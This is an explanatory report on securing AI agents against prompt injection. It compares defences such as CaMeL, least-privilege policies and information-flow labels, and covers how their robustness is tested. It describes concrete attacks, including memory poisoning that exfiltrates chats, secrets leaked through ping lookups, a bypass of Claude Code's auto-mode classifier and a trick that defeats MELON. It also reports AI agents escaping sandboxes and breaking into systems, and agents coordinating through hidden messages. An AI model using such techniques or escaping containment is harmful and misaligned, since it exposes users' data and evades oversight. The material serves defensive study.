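The Decoder covered the July results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article notes that the zero depends on auto mode, and contrasts it with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. A month before the Opus 5 results, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, argued at a security conference that prompt injection remains unsolved. Fogel said that models still have no reliable way to enforce different privileges for the developer's instructions, the user's questions and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

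The two positions are compatible. Browser agents with good safeguards now resist nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's tests, which is a large practical improvement. But even when a model's failure rate is low, the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with the number of attempts, whereas a parameterised query works as well on the millionth attempt as on the first. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 99% after 100, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others.

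Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on how much damage a successful attack can do. Suppose fraudsters send the support assistant 100 injected emails a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the rate for single attempts against Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark. On average, one email would succeed every ten days. If the refund tool can't pay more than $50, the company would lose at most about $5 a day, probably less than it loses to customers who make false refund claims.

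The calculation becomes unreliable once a fraudster finds wording that works. The 0.1% is an average over many attacks, most of which fail every time. He can send the successful one again or share it. The company might notice a run of similar refunds and stop them before losing much money. But it can't take back other customers' order records once the assistant has emailed them to a stranger, so it needs a limit on sharing them that holds whatever the incoming email says. Designs such as CaMeL try to enforce such limits in the program around the model.

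## Restricting what an agent can do with its tools

A torch app has one purpose, so its developer can set its permissions in advance, but an agent gets a new task in plain language each time it is used. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to say the job is done in a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent may open that page and write in its comment box, but access nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written this policy in advance, because it depends on the user's request.

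If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change. Software could clear the agent's memory and set new permissions from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its memory, the page it just read, including comments by strangers, can influence its next permissions.

Companies can avoid this problem by granting broad access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now routinely grants such access because its developers get more done that way. Anthropic says that better safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing.

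A list of permitted tools is too coarse a restriction, even for the support assistant, which has only a few. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The coalition recommends tying every action to a person, a resource and a condition. For the support assistant, that could mean permission to refund a particular customer for a particular order, only once and for no more than she paid.

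### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping the model outside the trust boundary because it may request anything. An attacker may have misled it, or it may have made a mistake or have the wrong goals. The paper takes five principles from older systems and applies them to eleven real attacks on agents.

One attack exploited the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. A malicious document or website could plant an instruction in this memory that made the app send the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server. The app sent them by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation text.

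In another attack, the attacker hid instructions in a code file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secrets such as access keys and include them in the address for ping, a network command. A computer looks up an address on a name server before contacting it, and this lookup carried the secrets to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted ping.

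| Principle | ChatGPT memory attack | Claude Code leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | The app could contact any server at any time | The agent could run shell commands with unrestricted arguments |
| Tamper resistance: attackers can't alter the trusted parts | A stranger's text got into a memory that the app trusted | – |
| Complete mediation: a monitor checks every request | – | – |
| Secure information flow: private data can't reach untrusted places | Conversations reached the attacker | Access keys reached the attacker |
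| Human weak link: the design allows for human mistakes | – | – |

All eleven attacks violated the principle on information flow. The Claude Code leak arguably violated the other two principles as well, since a developer's mistake let one command skip a check that similar commands had to pass.

An engineer could have stopped both attacks with a conventional defense, which is to let the software contact only a short list of servers. That would work for the support assistant, which needs only the mail server and the order system. It works less well for a general agent, because nobody can list in advance every website its tasks will require.

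### Separating instructions from data

The paper's first open problem is to define what it means for a model to separate instructions from data. Researchers would then need to find out whether they can build a capable model that provably meets the definition, and what tradeoffs that would involve.

Simple definitions rule out too much, such as a coding agent following an installation guide it needs. If an agent had to take the same actions whatever the data contained, the support assistant would have to refund every broken lamp or none. Conventional systems have a subtler rule, control-flow integrity, which limits a running program to the paths its designers allowed. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for which newly found instructions an agent may follow.

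*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a separation that depends on the model's own behaviour. Even a perfect separation would not stop false claims like the fraudster's, which need not contain any instruction.

### From a request to a policy

The second problem is to turn people's wishes into rules that software can enforce. Suppose the support company's manager writes, "Refund damaged goods, but be careful with large amounts." A programmer might translate this as:

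`allow refund(order, amount) if order.customer == sender and amount <= order.price - order.refunded and amount <= 50`

The rule is precise, but the programmer had to decide that "large" means more than $50, and had to leave out "damaged" because no field in the order system records it. The company can accept these compromises because it needs perhaps a dozen such rules, and the manager can read them all before the assistant starts work. A general agent needs new rules for every request, so a person can't check them all without losing most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

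The rules also need to apply at a level where it is possible to identify what an action does. An operating system's rules about files are too low-level to govern refunds, and rules about mouse clicks are of little use for a browser agent because it is hard to tell from a click alone what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a system called ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Posting a comment produces a recognisable message however the agent moves the mouse.

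Existing systems often ask a language model to translate the user's wishes into formal rules, and nobody verifies the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard of correctness. If N is the natural-language text and P the formal policy, then for every action a in every situation s,

N permits a in s if and only if P permits a in s.

Software can't check this directly because N is ambiguous, so the paper divides the problem into three. The first is to define what words such as "sensitive" refer to in a given system. The second is to find restricted forms of N and P that software can compare reliably enough to be useful. The third is to guarantee a limit on how far the translator can let P depart from N, including when the user changes the task halfway through.

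### Tracking information through a model

Permissions decide whether the assistant may read an order, and information-flow control limits where the order's details may go afterwards. The system labels each piece of data, and anything computed from several pieces gets all their labels:

L(output) = L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ …

An ordinary program keeps the labels separate because the line of code that prints a delivery date never reads the customer's complaint. With a language model, any part of the prompt may affect any word of the answer, so the system must give the answer every label in the prompt.

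Suppose the assistant's prompt contains an email from Maria Jansen, labelled "untrusted", and her order record, labelled "private". The assistant drafts the reply "Your lamp will arrive on Friday", which inherits both labels. To stop strangers from stealing order records, a strict policy forbids sending out private data under the influence of untrusted text. It therefore blocks every reply, even one that only thanks Maria for her message. A similar rule against untrusted text triggering payments blocks every refund. When everything carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem researchers call label explosion.

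The company can make two kinds of exception. Declassification permits a particular release of private data, such as sending order details to the email address stored with the order. If ordinary code fills in that address, the details go to Maria even when a stranger pretends to be her. Endorsement permits a particular use of untrusted data. For example, the program may accept an order number from an email after checking that the order belongs to the sender's address. Both exceptions are safe only if the prompt contains only one customer's records. The assistant should therefore start each email with an empty memory, or a reply to Maria could contain her neighbour's address.

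Exceptions are harder to write for an agent that does many kinds of task, so researchers would like more precise labels. Proposals include measuring how much information about each input an answer contains, removing an input and rerunning the model to see whether its action changes, and tracing an input's influence through the model's internal calculations. Removing Maria's email, for example, would make the refund request disappear, which would show that the email caused it. But an honest complaint would have the same effect as a fraudulent one, so the company would learn where the request came from but not whether to pay it.

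It is also unclear how finely to label a prompt. A system can label whole messages, or label text by the website it came from, but the tokens don't show where one source's influence ends.

### How CaMeL keeps the two apart

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, avoids label explosion by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on the "dual LLM" design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. In simplified form, CaMeL might produce this program:

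```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(address, "Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

It works in five steps.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program. It never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
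3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. A malicious email can make it return the wrong address but can't add a line to the program.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address gets the email's tags because it came from the email.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the values and their tags. If the policy doesn't recognise the address as trusted, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

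The original dual design lacked the last two steps, so an attacker could redirect a message by changing the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives designs like CaMeL a mathematical guarantee called noninterference, which means that changing data labelled "untrusted" can't change any value the program treats as trusted. Like the database's parameterised query, this guarantee holds even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided that the labels and the interpreter are correct.

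The guarantee doesn't ensure that what the quarantined model reports is true. Suppose the support company writes a program that issues a refund if the quarantined model finds that the goods arrived broken. The fraudster's note about an approved return can't add a step to the program, but the program can already issue a refund, and the fraudster can trigger it by convincing the model that the goods arrived broken.

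CaMeL's policies also look at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. No single tool call breaks that rule. CaMeL also discovers a forbidden step only when the program reaches it, perhaps after a lot of expensive work. CaMeLoT therefore translates the program into a diagram of its possible paths and checks them all before running it. One of its rules is

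AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

which means that on every path, at every step, no payment may have a recipient or an amount that came from an untrusted source. If some path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair its program. The diagram simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

### What the protection costs

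AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, contains 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary tasks in four groups: office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks for three of these groups. The attack success rates below are the shares of test cases in which those new attacks achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
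| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but two of the three models completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did without it. Other groups report similar losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 and let a few attacks through. *AgentSys* (2026) also found that CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini completed about 30% of tasks, and that it used 6.09 million tokens, while two other system-level defences used about 2.5 million each.

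Much of the loss comes from planning without seeing tool results. An ordinary agent reads a search result before deciding what to do with it, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for a result it will never see. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write a program with branches for what might appear, and a quarantined model then follows the program by reading the screenshots.

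Models that plan better should lose less task success under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on a benchmark in which several agents share industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The figures of 26% to 30% on AgentDojo come from small models and probably overstate the loss a company would see today.

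Less rigid designs give up some protection to keep the agent useful. With one open model, an agent defended by *Kairos* (2026) completed 84.6% of tasks, compared with 87.0% for an undefended agent. Attacks optimised against the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases, down from 52.4% without it.

### Simpler designs

A company whose agent has a narrow job may not need CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Two are the dual design and its extension to programs, which CaMeL uses, and the other four are simpler.

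| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Ask for an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about one document |
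| Context minimisation | Software turns the user's message into a request, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply | Influence the request, but not the wording of the reply |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The support company could combine them with a restricted answer. One model would read the email and return an order number and one of five categories, such as "late" or "damaged". Ordinary code would check that the order belongs to the sender and fetch the record. A second model would write the reply from the category and the record without seeing the email.

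Suppose a company's assistant can only sort each customer email into one of five categories, each with a standard reply. Instructions injected into an email could cause the assistant to misfile it, but couldn't make the assistant send anybody's records to a stranger. The drawback is that the assistant would handle unusual emails badly. A customer who explains that her neighbour took the parcel by mistake would get the standard reply about late deliveries. The company therefore needs a sixth category for unusual emails, which an employee would answer.

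Refunds don't fit the rule because the customer's email triggers a payment, which is a consequential action. The company can cap the amount the agent may refund, allow refunds only to the card used for the order, and leave larger refunds to an employee.

### Asking a person

Many agents rely on human approval as a last check. One problem is the volume of requests. If 150 of the support company's 1,000 daily emails ask for refunds and an employee spends a minute on each, approvals take two and a half hours a day. People who approve the same kind of request all morning stop reading. Expertise only partly helps, since Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

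The reviewer may also be unable to see the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that most users understand little of a computer command, and that an attacker can make a harmful one look harmless. A draft email can carry stolen data in invisible characters. Someone who approves messages by voice from a smartwatch has even less information to check. In the refund case, the employee reads the same false story as the model and may believe it too.

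Approval works better when requests are rare and specific. An employee can judge "pay $180 to the card used for this order, because the email reports damage" more easily than "allow the refund tool?" Information-flow labels can show that the request relies on the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work on agents that need to ask for approval less often because they plan their tasks to avoid depending on untrusted data.

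### Old answers and new problems

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that operating-system researchers solved many of these problems decades ago. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the program that runs the agent is the kernel (the core of an operating system), and tools are the requests that a user's programs make to the kernel.

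Researchers tried 16 attacks on four popular open-source agents, mostly with default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, the best known of the four. Seven worked on IronClaw, a version designed for security, although four others did not apply because it lacks the relevant features. None of the agents stopped one user from extracting another's data or an attacker from sending messages to outsiders.

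Operating systems have prevented the first of these for decades by giving each program its own memory, but the agents put everything in one shared context. Sandboxing, which restricts the files and other resources a program can reach, worked well where developers had applied it thoroughly. Nanobot, a small agent, blocked all five attacks in that group with its sandbox switched on. This is good evidence that agent developers have neglected known techniques, but weaker evidence that those techniques are enough. Pirch and colleagues concede that nobody has a reliable equivalent of the hardware rule that separates code from data.

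Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a review of 128 papers. They call the security problems of agents fundamentally different from those of traditional software, because an agent decides its own sequence of actions based on what it reads. They find that each kind of flexibility, such as a longer memory or a free choice of tools, gives attackers more opportunities.

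The two positions mostly concern different parts of the problem. Operating systems offer proven ways to enforce a rule, such as isolation and a monitor that checks every request. They help little in deciding what the rule should be when the task changes every few minutes, because they leave that decision to an administrator or app developer.

Others doubt that such restrictions can be reliably enforced. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) describes tests in which GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers often use to isolate untrusted programs. The conclusion was that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features that a capable agent can exploit.

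In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal evaluations escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to a faulty boundary rather than a failure of boundaries in general, because the isolation violated three of the five principles: least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the fact that agents in separate sandboxes influenced one another. Personal agents that share email and documents have the same opportunity, and he thinks these are the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next.

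The systems researchers' diagnosis is plausible, but after any escape someone could name a principle that the builders had broken. Engineers need to find the gap before the agents do, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when the boundary includes large general-purpose services. The paper argues more convincingly that explicit rules are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. Engineers can read, analyse and tighten a rule, and the tighter rule still forbids everything the old one did. Retraining a model to refuse one more action doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse the actions it refused before.

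The support company has an easier task than OpenAI had. Its assistant doesn't need a command line or general internet access, so the monitor has to check only a few kinds of request.

### Agents that are safe only on their own

The company might try to follow least privilege by splitting the assistant into one agent that reads the mail and another that issues refunds, with neither able to do the other's job. The fraudster's claim can still reach the second agent if the first passes it on in plain language, for example by writing, "The returns team has approved a full refund for this lamp." The second agent then receives the claim in a message from an agent it is set up to trust.

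Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when CaMeL protects every agent. They built a system in which a coordinating agent directed a database agent and a messaging agent. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted and didn't change their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added a step that sent the email.

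The flaw is general. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system of two or more agents can lose control of its plan if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents may freely pass results on in their instructions. Suppose agent A can read untrusted data and give orders to agent B. If A may include what it has read in its orders, the untrusted data can shape B's plan. Reversing the hierarchy doesn't help, because B can ask A for the data and then include it in a second order to A.

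Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, removes that freedom. It splits each request into a part for instructions, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and a part for data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. The interpreter also passes on the tags that record where each value came from. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when it protected each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% may understate the risk, because all of those successful attacks exploited the gap between agents, which the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to target. On the industrial benchmark, the extra protection lowered task success by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

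Multi-CaMeL assumes a strict hierarchy in which one owner controls every agent. CoSAI's rule for such chains is that an agent may not delegate more authority than it has. Agents with different owners raise problems that neither measure covers. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents could coordinate through messages with a hidden second meaning, which an overseer who reads every word might be unable to distinguish from ordinary ones. They say that such systems make these threats possible, but that many have not yet been widely observed.

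The support company will face a mild version of this problem once its customers have their own agents. An email from a customer's agent has no labels showing which parts the customer wrote and which the agent copied from a website, because the two companies share no interpreter that could have preserved those labels. Even if the customer's agent signed its messages, the assistant would still have to treat all of their text as untrusted.

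## Testing whether a defence works

When cryptographers call an encryption scheme secure, they mean that it withstands every attacker with limited computing power, including attackers who know exactly how it works. The definition has the form

for every attacker A that runs for at most T steps, P[A succeeds] ≤ ε,

where ε is tiny and T is more computation than anyone can buy. Such proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, but under that assumption they cover every possible attack.

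Developers of AI defences seldom have anything like this. They usually take a list of n known attack prompts, run each one against the defended model and report

static attack success rate = (number of prompts that succeed) / n.

A defence tested on a fixed list of attack prompts can stop all of them while blocking little else. A real attacker sees the defence, then looks for one prompt that gets past it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, notes that spotlighting and similar defences had mostly been tested on fixed sets of handwritten attacks.

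### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them.

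The tests used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that work. Search has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest. All four follow the same loop: propose some attacks, try them on the defended system, score the results and use the scores to propose better ones.

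AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, and contest participants found 265 attacks that worked. Prompt sandwiching, a related defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, did no better. One successful injection presented the attacker's steps as a routine access check needed for the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help much if the injection looks like part of fulfilling it.

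| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
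| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |

The attack on MELON shows how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. In MELON's second run, the agent only has to summarise what its tools returned, so any tool call it repeats from the first run must have come from the untrusted text. An attacker who knows this can add a note telling the agent to ignore the injected instructions when summarising. The agent then doesn't repeat the injected tool call in the second run, so MELON doesn't detect the attack.

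These attackers had advantages that a fraudster writing to a support mailbox would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and their search attack on the detectors used the detector's confidence score for each attempt. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break, so the 95% figure doesn't predict how an attack on the mailbox would fare. It does show that the near-zero figures aren't evidence of security. The results don't extend to designs such as CaMeL, because all 12 defences depend on a model's behaviour rather than on rules that ordinary code enforces.

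### Four scores for one defence

Even an adaptive test depends on how good the attacker is. Meta-SecAlign has undergone several adaptive tests, including one in *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and one in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Attack | Success against Meta-SecAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original report | Fixed list, agent tasks | 2% |
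| Nasr and colleagues | Search, agent tasks | 96% |
| *PISmith* | Trained attacker, one attempt, tasks without tools | 87%, or 99% after more varied training |
| He and colleagues | Search with a small attacker model, up to 248 attempts on each of 40 agent tasks | 12.5% |

The 12.5% is weak evidence for the defence because the search rarely hijacked the undefended model either. It succeeded against that model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on seven of the 40 tasks, and Meta-SecAlign reduced this to five. The same search can work well, since it hijacked an undefended 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI on 37 of the 40. More likely, the Llama model wasn't capable enough to do what the attacker wanted, as it completed only 40% of its ordinary tasks.

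Tests also need to run long enough to expose a defence's weaknesses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds that tried to make models leak protected information. The best defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported a perfect score. Output filtering, which checks a reply before it leaves the system, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

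### The dispute over Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, so a classifier now replaces most requests for human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5.

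The test's strengths were that an outside company ran it and Anthropic never saw the scenarios. But the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode.

The result is also weak evidence of what auto mode adds, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09% without it. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to block. The test was more informative about OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, where an automatic reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, or from 137 successful attempts to 42.

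In a tougher test of the classifier, described in Anthropic's announcement, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, written the day after the announcement, Willison (2026) asked for independent confirmation of the reported figure of zero. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool secretly steals data, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this attack.

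Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 to run an attacker's code with auto mode on, as he reported under the name wunderwuzzi (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, which led it to download an archive of encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder. But the archive also contained a file with the same name as a standard Python module. When Claude ran its decoder in the same folder, Python loaded the attacker's file instead of the real module.

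Rehberger tried three variants five times each. Two worked three times each and the other worked four times, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

Each of Claude's steps was reasonable on its own, which makes such an attack hard to detect for a classifier that reviews one action at a time. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) explains that the classifier sees the agent's proposed actions but not what the tools return. This protects the classifier from injected text, but it probably also kept it from seeing the planted file. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

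Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, auto mode is a convenience feature that relies on a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. This reply is consistent with the original announcement, which warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, but it is harder to reconcile with how prominently Anthropic presented the figure of zero. Crosley thinks the company should never have marketed that number as a property of the product, which seems right, because it came from 72 scenarios.

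Others besides Rehberger have got past auto mode. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack, on other models, that ran code despite both auto mode and Codex's reviewer. The code ran when a user asked the agent to check a software library for security flaws.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that 720 attempts all fail is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

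p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%.

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. But the testers ran each scenario ten times, and an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%.

The truth is probably in between. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, 720 runs are equivalent to roughly 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, that gives 131 runs and a bound of about 2.3%.

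The 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter should also be grouped by campaign. If they came from 30 campaigns of 500 rounds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 9.5% per campaign. This is a good result, but less conclusive than 15,000 independent failures would be.

Even with a 0.1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

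If each attempt has a 0.42% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a more than 98% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, a tester would need to make about 58,000 independent attempts without a single success.

The bounds apply only to further attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs used. Rehberger's attack was of a different kind, so no number of attempts from the same source would have covered it. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's argument that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction. The attacker had arranged the files so that an otherwise harmless command did damage.

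Rehberger's figures are imprecise. With the variants pooled, the attack succeeded in ten of 15 runs, with a 95% interval from 38% to 88%, and he warned that the sample was small. The figures also come from one carefully built attack, so they can't show how often auto mode fails in general. These limits hardly matter to someone deciding whether to rely on auto mode, because an attacker can repeat a method that works even a third of the time.

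### Counting attacks and counting techniques

He et al. found that it can be misleading for a vendor to boast that it trained or tested its agent on thousands of successful attacks. They had two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

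The researchers then trained the model to resist each collection and tested it with three attacks it hadn't seen. They repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and with two training methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and imitation of recorded good behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

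| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. This is weak evidence, because two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. Even the largest, 19 tasks against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the collections were equally good and the two sets of results were independent. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than on typical tasks.

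He and his colleagues suspect that the attackers kept reusing a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers had incentives to vary their attacks, but the incentives were based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful injection misleads the agent, and software condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of techniques. Another model then rates, from 0 to 1, how well the known techniques explain a new attack. If E is this rating, the attacker's extra reward is

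1 − E if the attack works, and 0 if it fails.

A reworded copy of an old attack therefore earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's collection, the largest of the three, produced the strongest defence in every setup, so size did no harm when the attacks were varied. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown lack of variety to be the only cause, and that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

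### Faulty judges, changing models and lost usefulness

Testers who run thousands of attacks often use another language model to judge whether each one succeeded. When few attacks succeed, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real successes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. The tester would report about 110 successes, or 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

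An adaptive attack makes false positives a bigger problem, because the search keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including text that the judge wrongly counts as a success. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. A judge can also miss attacks that worked, and these errors are harder to notice. If the same model serves as both filter and judge, it may miss the same attack in both roles, and the tester will record that attack as a failure. For agents, ordinary code can often judge the result, for example by checking whether money left the account.

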